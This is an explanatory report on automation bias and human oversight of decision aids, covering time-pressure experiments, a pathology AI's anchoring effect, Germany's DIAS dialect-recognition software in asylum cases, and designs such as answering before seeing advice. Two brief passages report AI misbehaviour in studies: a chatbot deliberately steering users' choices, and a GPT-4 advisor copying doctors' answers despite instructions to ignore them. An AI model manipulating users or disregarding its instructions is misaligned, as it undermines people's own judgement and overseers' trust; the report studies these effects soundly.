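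Time pressure improved performance by correcting under-reliance on the aid. According to Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, participants in a 2009 study by Rice and Keller who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Hurried participants tended to comply with the aid, and they matched or exceeded its performance. Tunstall and Rice then varied the difficulty of the search and found that haste helped less when targets were easy to find. People can find an easy target themselves even in a short time, so they have less to gain from the aid.

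Operators who learn to comply with an aid under time pressure can keep complying after the pressure ends. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) had 72 students complete two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who were hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were hurried again, because they kept complying. This helped them because the aid was so accurate. If operators formed the same habit during a busy period and the program later became less accurate, perhaps after a change in the categories, the habit would add errors.

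Several differences could explain why the Berlin experiments did not reproduce these results. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier time limits were much tighter, which may have forced people to depend on the aid, and that their own aid was less reliable and their task fairly easy. These reasons fit the 2021 study best, but they do not fully explain the 2022 experiments, where time pressure brought no overall benefit even with a highly reliable aid.

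People can use an aid more often without accepting more of its answers. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) studied people matching missiles to missions using a planning program. Under time pressure, participants used the program more often, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on managing uncrewed vehicles. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds, but showing them more about the program's reasoning helped.

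### A number beside the image

Time pressure may affect specialists differently from novices looking for knives. The best evidence on specialists comes from an experiment in which pathology experts estimated tumour-cell percentages twice, the second time with an AI's estimate in view. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Three publications appear to analyse this experiment, so their findings do not independently confirm one another.

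The percentage matters because some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert had switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Switching corrected an error in 29 cases and created one in the other 38. Those 38 negative consultations make up the 7% rate.

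Among these changes, the AI introduced more classification errors than it corrected. Yet the experts' average error in estimating the percentage fell from about 14.4 points to 12.0. This is possible because estimates can move closer to the true percentage for most images but cross the threshold in the wrong direction for some. An office that turns a score into a category needs to measure errors in both.

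The time limit did not change the number of negative consultations, which was 19 out of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The table compares the size of the errors in the two conditions.

| Average distance from the true percentage | No limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| All estimates, without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| All estimates, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
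| Negative consultations only | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI appears to have prevented most of the harm that time pressure did to performance, as the aid did in some of the luggage experiments. But the difference between the harm with the AI and without it was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because negative consultations under the countdown were further from the truth. But there were only 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without, and the errors varied widely, so chance could easily have produced that difference too.

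The AI's number may also have acted as an *anchor*, a figure that pulls a person's own estimate towards it. A simple way to describe the pull is a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own first estimate + *w* × machine's estimate

If an expert's first estimate is 20%, the AI gives 40% and *w* is 0.41, the final estimate is 28.2%. The expert has moved less than halfway towards the AI's estimate, but that is enough to change the sample's category.

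In their 2026 analysis, Rosbach and colleagues separately estimated the weights experts gave to the AI's number and to their own earlier estimate. Under the time limit, the weight of the AI's number rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The AI influenced experts less when it was inaccurate, but it still influenced them. Experts with more years in the profession relied on the AI less.

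Giving advice a weight near one half is sensible when two equally good judges estimate the same quantity independently, though Rosbach and colleagues note that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Moving towards the machine's answer becomes harmful when the machine is clearly the poorer judge of the case.

The estimated weights probably exaggerate the AI's influence, because the expert's own estimate was two weeks old. Suppose the true share was 30%, an expert first estimated 20%, and the AI estimated 28%. On a second look, the expert might have said 27% without any advice, just by judging better that day, but the analysis would count this as movement towards the AI. No group made the second estimate without the AI, so the experiment cannot separate the AI's influence from such changes. The problem also affects the comparison between time limits. Hurried first estimates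 are less accurate, so they would predict the second estimate less well, and the AI would seem more influential even if its influence had not changed.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Inaccurate advice can also do harm without changing the operator's answer, by reinforcing the operator's own mistake. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) call this *false confirmation* in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*.

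In the pathology experiment, experts aligned more closely with the AI when its wrong estimate resembled their own earlier error. Time pressure appeared to weaken this link, though it seemed to increase experts' overall alignment with the AI. One possible reason is that hurried experts have less time to form an opinion for the AI to confirm. Another is that an estimate made in ten seconds, two weeks earlier, is a poor record of what the expert was thinking when the AI's number appeared.

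False confirmation is hard to see in an office's records because the entry matches the suggestion and no one has changed anything. It does damage by leaving in place errors that operators would have corrected if the machine had suggested a different answer or none.

### More cases than time allows

People often rush because they have many cases to classify, not because each case has its own time limit. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured how people's accuracy changed as the number of cases rose. Participants watched a simulated radar screen, clicked on moving objects to read their speed, altitude and other details, and used printed rules to label each one hostile or non-hostile. Each round lasted two minutes and contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects.

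Anyone who applied the rules perfectly would have flagged 87% of the hostile objects (the true positive rate) and 4.6% of the others (the false positive rate). Kaza and colleagues found that a very simple model came within about ten percentage points of the measured rates. In the model, each object takes 12 seconds, so a person finishes ten per round. The system labels any that remain by what amounts to a coin toss, as it did in the experiment. The model gives these rates:

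| Objects in two minutes | Hostile objects flagged | Other objects flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 or 9 | 87% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 75% | 20% |

A simpler automatic classifier flagged 81% of the hostile objects and 18% of the others. The person is better than this classifier with nine objects and worse with fifteen, so which of them should decide can depend on the number of cases.

The decline in the table comes entirely from objects that participants left unclassified, which the system then classified at random, and not from poorer judgement of each object. In a real control room, those objects would wait in a queue. The measured rates also exclude the 10 of 28 participants who completed less than 55% of the objects, so they describe people who could roughly keep up.

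Kaza and colleagues used these rates to decide which cases the program should pass to a person. For each case, the program computes the probability *p* that the object is hostile. Let *M* be the cost of a missed hostile object and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the program decides, it chooses the cheaper label, so its expected cost is

the smaller of *p M* and (1 − *p*) *F*

If the person decides, with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* at the current workload, the expected cost is

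*p* (1 − *s*) *M* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) *F*

The difference between the two is the saving from referring the case. For a given workload, the program refers the cases with the largest savings. It repeats the calculation for every possible workload, using the person's accuracy at that workload, and chooses the workload with the largest total saving.

The experiment used penalties of 12 for a miss and 8 for a false alarm. Suppose ten objects each have a 40% probability of being hostile and five have a 5% probability. With the rates from the simple model, referring the first ten to a person reduces the expected penalty by about 39.6, while referring all fifteen reduces it by only 21.1. Having a person review the extra five helps little and makes that person less accurate on the other ten.

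In a test with 14 people, this rule led to significantly lower costs than always referring seven randomly chosen objects. The workloads were similar, so the gain came mainly from choosing the right cases. However, random referral is a weak baseline, and the study did not compare the rule with referring the cases the program was least sure of. In computer simulations, the rule did almost as well with the same number of referrals in every batch, which would suit an office that wants a steady workload.

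The rule assumes that a person is equally accurate on every referred case. That was reasonable in this experiment, where the objects were similarly difficult and people had printed rules, but it isn't for survey answers. A survey office would have to measure its coders' accuracy on the doubtful cases at several workloads. The participants also never saw the program's opinion, so the study shows when to ask for a person's judgement, but not whether a busy person would accept a wrong suggestion.

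### From a countdown to a full shift

When each case has its own countdown, time saved on one case can't be used on another. During a shift, an operator who accepts an obvious suggestion can use the time saved on a difficult call. Suppose an office codes 60 documents in six hours, or six minutes each. If good suggestions cut the time for 40 easy documents to four minutes each, the operator has ten minutes for each of the other 20. The suggestions could then reduce errors even in cases where the program is no help. An experiment with a separate time limit for each image cannot detect this effect. If managers respond to the faster coding by assigning more documents, the benefit disappears.

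Rosbach and colleagues point out that in pathology, pressure comes from the volume of samples rather than a time limit on each one. Setting the same time limit for everyone also puts more pressure on slow workers than on fast ones. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (2026) notes that some researchers avoid this by basing each person's limit on how fast they work without one.

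Experiments that last about an hour also leave out fatigue. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 professional screeners at an international airport inspect cabin baggage for up to 60 minutes at a time, instead of the usual 20, over four months. The system inserted artificial images of weapons into real bags, and the researchers measured how often the screeners noticed them. This detection rate stayed stable over a session when the workload was low or average, but declined when it was high. Over time, the screeners also became slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search, although nobody had given them a shorter deadline.

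The effect on the airport's overall results was small. Screeners who worked longer sessions detected 85.5% of the inserted weapons, compared with 85.7% for a control group. The workload was high for only 15% of images. Differences between individual screeners mattered far more than workload or time. The screeners could also stop when they felt tired, which a call-handler with people waiting often cannot do.

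The laboratory results are good evidence that a few seconds more or less can change how much people search, and that accurate, well-timed advice can make up for some of the loss. But the experiments with advice did not follow anyone through a working day, and the airport study did not test advice from a machine. We therefore cannot use them to predict how many more wrong suggestions an asylum officer will accept in the sixth interview of the day than in the first. Limiting the seconds per image does not reproduce the officer's situation well, because the officer has time to check a suggestion but may have to delay the next applicant to do it.

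## How a wrong entry persists after registration

An asylum officer who accepts a wrong suggestion rarely finds out, because the file passes to colleagues who never met the applicant. In the mother's call to the British police, the next person to read the log doubted the category and changed it. Nobody can count on such a correction in an asylum case, which may last for months, long enough for a mistake about someone's origin to affect the questions officials ask and the evidence they collect. The mistake may also end up in the data used to train the next version of the program.

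In Germany, for example, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses a program called DIAS to estimate which dialect an applicant speaks. Origin matters because officials judge the danger an applicant would face at home. BAMF presented the software in July 2017, after a German soldier known as Franco A. had passed himself off as a Syrian refugee. DW's *Refugee agency unveils ID technology* (2017) quotes the government's commissioner for refugee management, who said the software would have caught him. It also quotes a critic who pointed out that Franco A. had spoken only French. Officials had made the error without a machine, and an interviewer who expected to hear Arabic could have noticed it.

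### Two minutes on the telephone

BAMF records applicants aged 14 or over who have no valid passport or equivalent document, or whose papers or statements it doubts. Truthful people can easily fall into this group. *Digitalisierung von Migrationskontrolle* (2019), by the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, explains that some applicants lose their passports on the journey or have them taken by smugglers, and that in some countries few people own one.

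The recording normally takes place when the person lodges the application, before the main interview. BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), a tutorial for staff, sets out the procedure:

1. A staff member enters the applicant's file number and personal number, and the program checks that they match.
2. The program rings an office telephone. The applicant takes the receiver and speaks for at least two minutes, usually describing a picture in their mother tongue.
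3. The program compares the recording with its models of different dialects and displays a report.
4. The staff member checks the sound quality and repeats the recording if it is too short or too noisy.
5. With one click, the staff member sends the report to the electronic case file.

The report gives percentages, which might be 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi, to use an example from Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The program covers those three dialects as well as Egyptian Arabic, Iraqi Arabic, Dari and Farsi. BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and dropped it in April 2023.

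The check in step 4 covers the recording, not the result. BAMF confirms in *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), a reply to a freedom of information request, that neither linguists nor native speakers re-examine the program's analysis. An official later notes by hand whether the report supports the applicant's account, which turns percentages about the person's speech into one of two categories about their claim.

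In an invented case, a woman from eastern Syria grew up near the Iraqi border and speaks much like people on the other side. The program classifies her speech as Iraqi Arabic with high probability. This may be correct about her dialect, but her file now contains a report that does not support her true statement that she is Syrian.

### What the 85% measures

Most of the official figures come from written answers by the federal government (Bundesregierung) to members of parliament. In *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2017), the government put the software's error rate at about 20% and acknowledged that there were no established scientific findings on automatic recognition.

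It later stopped using the term. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, from August 2022, maintains that no error rate exists because the results are only hints. It instead gives a "recognition rate", which was about 80% for the Arabic dialects until 2020 and 85% after BAMF retrained the models in 2021. The rate for Dari and Farsi was 73%. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, from November 2023, gives 87% for the Arabic dialects, although Beck reports that BAMF now speaks of "up to 85%".

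These rates come from overall tests. The answers do not state how many recordings the tests used, who the speakers were or how the program performed on each Arabic dialect. The rates are also unrelated to the percentages in an individual report, although an interviewer who sees "85%" in both places could easily confuse the two.

BAMF first tried the software at its Bamberg centre between April and July 2017 and began a wider pilot that September. The government expected evaluation results in 2018, but in July 2022 BAMF was still planning an evaluation. A technical university in Nuremberg carried one out in 2024, but nobody had published the results by June 2026.

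The program's training data are uneven. In 2022 they included 6,680 recordings of Levantine Arabic, but only 1,158 of Iraqi Arabic and 614 of Dari. Most came from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Verfassungsblog, linguists last properly checked the data in 2023.

The government's figures by nationality suggest that the results can be unstable. The table shows the share of reports that did not support the applicant's account.

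| Nationality | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yemen | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| Sudan | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Syria | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Morocco | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| All | 22.5% | 23.7% |

A change in the software or in how staff used it is more likely to explain the eightfold difference within months than a drop in Yemenis' honesty. However, the government offers no explanation, and the 2022 figure for Yemen is based on fewer than 200 recordings. The program has no model of Sudanese Arabic.

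Linguists object to inferring origin from speech at all, because people's speech changes over their lives, especially if they spend years in other countries, and dialects do not stop at borders. In *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin*, the legal researcher Cecilia Manzotti adds that nationality is a legal status, while speech shows at most where somebody has lived and mixed with others. Even a program that recognised every dialect perfectly would still cast doubt on the woman from the border.

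Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplies most of the training data, said in AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* that sharply distinguishing spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto was "probably pretty much hopeless". His comment was not about Arabic, and he stressed that he was not an expert on Persian languages.

BAMF replies that the software is only an aid. It says the results have no value as proof, officers must weigh them with everything else in the file, and a mismatch simply helps an interviewer ask better questions. But the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, BAMF's internal instruction for asylum staff, describes a larger role for the analysis, as support for verifying or falsifying the country of origin.

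### Who the doubts fall on

To judge how much a hint of this kind should count, suppose that 950 of 1,000 applicants are truthful about their origin, 50 are not, and the software is right 85% of the time in both groups. A *flag* is a report that does not support the applicant's account. Some numbers in the table end in .5 because they are averages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
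| Truthful | 142.5 | 807.5 | 950 |
| Untruthful | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| All | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

About 77% of the people flagged are truthful. A flag still raises the probability of a false claim from 5% to 23%, which justifies asking another question but is a poor reason to disbelieve the answer. BAMF is therefore right to describe the result as a hint, provided that its officers treat it as one.

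The share of flags that fall on truthful people depends heavily on how many applicants are untruthful, which nobody knows. If 10% were untruthful, truthful people would receive 61% of the flags, and if 30% were, they would receive 29%. These figures assume that the program is equally accurate for truthful and untruthful applicants, which overstates its ability to detect false claims. A Lebanese applicant who claims to be Syrian may speak Levantine Arabic, as many Syrians do, so the program could recognise the dialect correctly and still support a false claim.

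Official figures allow a rough check of the example. Under its assumptions, the software would flag at least 15% of applicants even if all of them were truthful. Riemer, Rau and Schalast report in *Registration of the asylum application* that the actual shares were 22% in 2022, 19% in the first half of 2023 and 9% in the first half of 2024. The example therefore cannot describe the last period. The software may have improved, or BAMF may have used it on different people, since the number of uses fell from 22,947 to 2,431 between the first halves of 2023 and 2024.

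The low figure measures how often the software agreed with applicants, although Riemer and colleagues present it as a gain in accuracy. A program that agreed with every applicant would score 100%.

### How a flag shapes the interview

The interviewer reads the report while preparing. If it points to another country, BAMF's instruction requires the interviewer to put the contradiction to the applicant and let them explain. This is a real safeguard, and the woman from the border may clear it up in two sentences.

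It also means that she sees the machine's answer before reaching her own. Manzotti argues that the result steers the interview, when the interview should come first, and finds it hard to believe that the result creates no prejudice. Extra questions can do harm even if the interviewer is fair. Suppose a truthful person gives a wrong or confused answer to 3% of questions about local towns, customs and geography. The chance of at least one slip is 26% with ten such questions and 60% with 30.

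An official who reads the file later finds a software report suggesting that the applicant is not from Syria and an interview in which the applicant stumbled over questions about Syrian geography. The report prompted those questions, so treating the two as independent reasons for doubt is another case of correlation neglect.

Interviews may correct most false flags, but if they cleared nine in ten of those in the example, about 14 truthful people in every 1,000 would still be under suspicion. The real number is unknown because nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how far officers rely on the software. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018) reports that 427 of 2,333 results were unsupportive, but has no information on how many led to a refusal. According to Verfassungsblog, BAMF cannot say precisely how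 officers weigh the software's report, and does not specifically train them to deal with automation bias when using it.

A direct test would give comparable asylum officers the same files with a correct report, a wrong report or no report, and compare their decisions. The laboratory evidence on wrong advice is a reason to run that test, but it cannot show how often a wrong report would mislead asylum officers.

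Some wrong entries become obvious during the interview. *Translation during interviews* (Tünews international, 2026) reports that, according to BAMF, staff ask for the applicant's preferred language at the start and record it in the file. If someone enters the wrong one, the interpreter and the applicant will struggle to understand each other, and the interviewer can call another interpreter. An incorrect flag about origin doesn't disrupt the conversation, and a hesitant answer seems to confirm the flag.

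### Contesting an entry

The woman can dispute the result during the interview and offer other evidence, but documents may be hard to obtain from a state she has fled. Correcting the entry may therefore be harder than creating it, which took a two-minute recording and a click.

The applicant has no right to demand a second test from an expert. BAMF can commission a linguist to analyse a new recording of about 30 minutes, and it gives that analysis more weight than the software's. It commissions one only in exceptional cases, when serious doubts remain after the interview. A software result that contradicts the applicant's account does not automatically lead to a linguist's analysis.

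Applicants also have difficulty challenging a result without knowing how the program produced it. BAMF does not explain the algorithm to them, and official descriptions conflict. In 2017 the Bundesregierung told parliament that the software did not use machine learning, but in its 2022 answer it listed the training recordings for each model. BAMF refused to release its data protection assessment, arguing that applicants could use details of the program to practise a more favourable way of speaking. That argument has some force for the workings of the models, but it is much weaker for error rates by dialect, because those would not show applicants how to imitate an accent.

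According to Beck, no court cases about DIAS were pending as of June 2026. This is weak evidence that the system makes few errors if applicants cannot tell how much its result counted against them. An office that estimates its errors from complaints will miss those that people could not detect, prove or afford to challenge, even if the law provides for human review.

Correcting the first entry may not be enough. Authorities store personal data from registration in a central register of foreigners, which several other public bodies can consult. Manzotti notes that amending a record of nationality during an asylum procedure can be extremely complex.

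The difficulty could spread beyond Germany. BAMF has led a European language analysis pilot that tested how agencies could exchange speech samples. Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland took part. BAMF demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland but did not give the program to other countries. In 2023, the European Union Asylum Agency published a more ambitious plan for a shared language detection tool backed by human analysts. It expects the plan to take ten years.

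Manzotti expects officials to use a language analysis tool in the screening that the EU's asylum reform introduces from June 2026, although the regulation does not mention language analysis. Officials must finish screening at the border within seven days. The nationality they record helps determine whether a person enters a faster procedure with fewer safeguards. Applicants may say that an entry is wrong, and officials must note the objection, but Manzotti finds no way for applicants to challenge the entry at that stage.

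The reform also brings some help. The Bundesregierung's *IT-Umstellung in Verbindung mit der Umsetzung der GEAS-Reform* (2026) describes new equipment for making the audio recordings of asylum interviews that EU rules require. A recording would let the woman show that she had explained where her dialect came from, even if the written record omitted her explanation. The government is also developing software to correct and delete entries in Eurodac, the EU's asylum database. DIAS is not on the list of BAMF systems that the government is adapting for the reform.

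### When the record becomes the answer key

To measure a program's accuracy, its developers need correct answers to compare its output with. The easiest source is the entries already on file, but operators made many of those after seeing the program's suggestions.

Suppose a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Operators accept all 900 right suggestions and correct only 40 of the 100 wrong ones, so the final record contains 940 right entries and 60 wrong ones. Measured against that record, the machine appears to be 96% accurate instead of 90%, because its 60 uncorrected mistakes count as right answers.

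If *a* is the machine's accuracy and *r* is the share of its mistakes that operators correct, and they leave its right answers alone, then

apparent accuracy = 1 − *r* (1 − *a*)

| Mistakes corrected | Right entries in the record | Machine's apparent accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 98% | 92% |
| 40% | 94% | 96% |
| 20% | 92% | 98% |
| 0% | 90% | 100% |

The machine appears more accurate when operators correct fewer of its entries. A manager who sees an apparent accuracy of 96% may decide that staff can check less, which would raise the figure further. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics avoided this problem by using its independent expert codes as the standard.

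The surviving mistakes do more damage if the office trains the next version on the same record. A new version that reproduced the record exactly would be right 94% of the time, up from 90%, because it would have learned from the 40 corrections. But it would also have learned the 60 mistakes as right answers. The machine tends to make these errors and operators tend to miss them, so both are likely to do so again. A test against the record will never reveal them.

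If officials recorded the woman as Iraqi and developers used that entry to label her speech, the next version would be trained on one more example linking her way of speaking to Iraq.

It is unclear whether officers' mistakes about nationality have entered the training data for DIAS. The German government acknowledges that BAMF trained the Arabic models partly on its own anonymised recordings, but does not explain how BAMF decided which dialect each recording contained. Such mistakes could have entered the data if the labels came from case files, but not if linguists labelled the speech by listening to it.

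A second BAMF program carries a similar risk. It searches interview transcripts for passages that the security authorities may need to know about, such as evidence of serious crimes. Officials rate the passages it highlights and can mark others, and a central unit reviews their reports. The Bundesregierung says that developers trained the program on about 50,000 extracts from past interviews and update it continually, but does not say whether officials' ratings become training labels. If they do, a passage that both the program and the official overlooked could enter the next training set as harmless.

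BAMF monitors this program by counting how many documents it processes and how many officials report, but keeps no error rate. These counts can reveal large numbers of useless highlights, but not passages that everyone missed. Unlike with DIAS, the government says it gives staff dedicated training on automation bias for this program.

### Losing the ability to judge unaided

Operators can correct 40% of a machine's mistakes only if they can still recognise them, and Bainbridge's warning that unused skills deteriorate applies here too. The most direct recent evidence from experienced professionals is the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study. After the clinics introduced a program that marks possible growths, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma without its help fell by about a fifth.

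The doctors were not using the program during those examinations, so they could not have been waiting for its marks. This makes the result better evidence of lost skill than experiments in which people search less while an aid is running. But the study is a before-and-after comparison, so the result could have other causes. The doctors may also have lost the habit of careful searching rather than the ability, in which case practice might restore it quickly. Sánchez's 2026 review covers the study but does not count as a second measurement.

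For an asylum interviewer, the corresponding skill is working out where someone comes from by listening and asking questions. An experienced officer who always reads a dialect report first may get out of practice, and a new officer may never learn to form a view without one. Offices still need people who can work without a report, because programs sometimes become unavailable, as BAMF's Pashto model did in April 2023.

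The feedback loop can also hide a loss of skill. If operators in the earlier example came to correct only 20% of the machine's mistakes instead of 40%, wrong entries would rise from 60 to 80 per 1,000. The machine's apparent accuracy would also rise, from 96% to 98%, so an office that tracked only agreement would conclude that its software had improved.

To notice the decline, the office would have to test its staff on cases without suggestions and compare their answers with an independent source. BAMF once had something close to this in its linguists' reports, which also showed officers whether their suspicions had been right. According to the Bundesregierung, 160 of the 292 reports that BAMF commissioned in 2017 confirmed the origin the officer had suspected. This 55% rate comes from doubtful cases, so it is a poor measure of officers' everyday accuracy, but tracking it each year could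 have shown whether their judgement was changing. By 2023 the government no longer counted the reports.

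## Designs meant to keep the operator's judgement independent

BAMF could show its interviewers the dialect report only after they have formed their own view, word the report differently, or require a further step before they act on it. These remedies address different reasons why interviewers wrongly accept a report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which catalogues designs for human oversight, lists anchoring, automation bias, fatigue from tedious checking and mental overload among the problems to prevent. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. For example, a compulsory question on every screen might reduce automation bias but increase fatigue.

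### Answering before seeing the advice

If operators enter their own answer first, the machine's answer cannot replace their search for evidence or anchor their estimate.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own answers. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its view with the doctor's and comment on any disagreement. 27 doctors saw its diagnoses and proposed next steps before answering. The other 43 answered with the help of ordinary reference works, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise them. Physicians scored the results without knowing which group they came from.

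| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% | not reported |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. But doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the part covering the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored higher than the unaided doctors, so relying on it improved their scores, whereas relying on a weaker AI would add errors. The result therefore does not show that AI advice should generally come first.

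Among doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12, or about 8%. No group reconsidered their answers without the AI, so some of these changes may have come from thinking again rather than from the AI's advice.

Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. The extra time was 9% to 15%, which may be acceptable for a ten-minute diagnosis.

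The trial also revealed a flaw in this arrangement. The AI received the doctor's answers along with the case and seems to have copied from them, even though it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. A second opinion that repeats the operator's answer is poor confirmation and will correct fewer mistakes. The program should therefore work out its answer from the case alone, which takes none of the operator's time.

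Everett and colleagues credit their design for the gains because an earlier trial, which used the same cases and an ordinary chatbot, found no significant improvement. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so experience with AI may explain part of the difference in results.

An emergency call-handler cannot spare another minute, but a control room could use a quicker version. Call-handlers choose a category anyway, so the program could wait for their choice and show a message only if its own category differs. If the call-handler and the program are each right in 80% of calls and their errors are independent, their categories will differ in about a third of calls. If each message takes 15 seconds to deal with, the messages will add an average of about five seconds per call.

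### When the first answer sticks

People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. The child-welfare teams in Douglas County saw the risk score after reaching a view, and researchers found only two decisions that it changed. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern among people reading product reviews. An AI summary had the most influence when it came before customers' reviews, and when it came afterwards, people often didn't revise their opinions. Opinions about products aren't right or wrong, so this is only indirect evidence about registration.

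Answering first can therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance. In an invented example, operators working alone are right in 80% of cases, and their errors are independent of the machine's. Operators who answer first adopt the machine's answer in 40% of the cases where only the machine is right and in 10% of the cases where only the operator is right. Operators who see the advice first end up with the machine's answer in 70% and 35% of those cases, respectively. The table shows the operators' final accuracy.

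| Machine's accuracy | Own answer first | Advice first |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 85% | 85.6% | 87.7% |
| 70% | 83.2% | 81.4% |

Having operators answer before they see the machine's answer gives better results with the less accurate machine and worse results with the more accurate one. An office therefore needs to know how accurate its machine is before it decides whether operators should answer first.

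Distrust of machines might make operators cling to their own answers even more. In an experiment with more than 70 doctors reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), the advice affected accuracy, but the doctors showed some prejudice against the machine's reading compared with a human's. People do not always show this prejudice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) presents data from a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people revised their beliefs in much the same way whether the advice was labelled "human" or "AI".

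### A pause or a question before accepting

If people accept suggestions to save effort, a step that requires some effort might make them think. Psychologists call such a step a *cognitive forcing function*. Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine are examples.

Much of the later research builds on *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some versions of the screen showed its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others made participants answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to replace.

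| | Meals where the AI was wrong | All meals |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps reduced the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed, from 64% to 48%. All three worked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than a delay.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the steps also made participants reject more correct suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy on the meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. There were three times as many of these meals as others, so the 5-point loss almost cancelled the 19-point gain on the others. If people reacted in the same way to a better machine, the steps would lower overall accuracy once the machine was right in more than about 80% of cases. At 95%, they would lower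 it by almost 4 points.

The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire. In the higher-scoring half of participants, the share of wrong suggestions followed fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff may resist the designs that help them most.

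A forcing step can also be a question, and the choice of question seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. One group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, another to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third to do both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load, although participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Asking both may have been worse than asking one. For the mother's call to the police, a question about assumptions might be whether choosing "concern for welfare" means assuming that nobody is holding her son.

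Other recent tests have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without a warning, people accepted 71.7% of the steered choices, and a warning at the moment of decision cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, it had no detectable benefit over no warning. Each group had only 30 people, and resisting manipulation differs from spotting an honest mistake, so the result only justifies testing a plain warning before demanding written reasons. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing steps did not reduce the influence of a biased AI.

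The delay can easily take more time than the advice saves. A 30-second wait would cancel the time that OPERAS saved the French coders, unless they spent the wait reading the job description. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most effective steps for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If one case in ten triggered the wait, the average delay would be three seconds per case. The program could select these cases with a probability threshold, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does.

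### Explanations that operators can check

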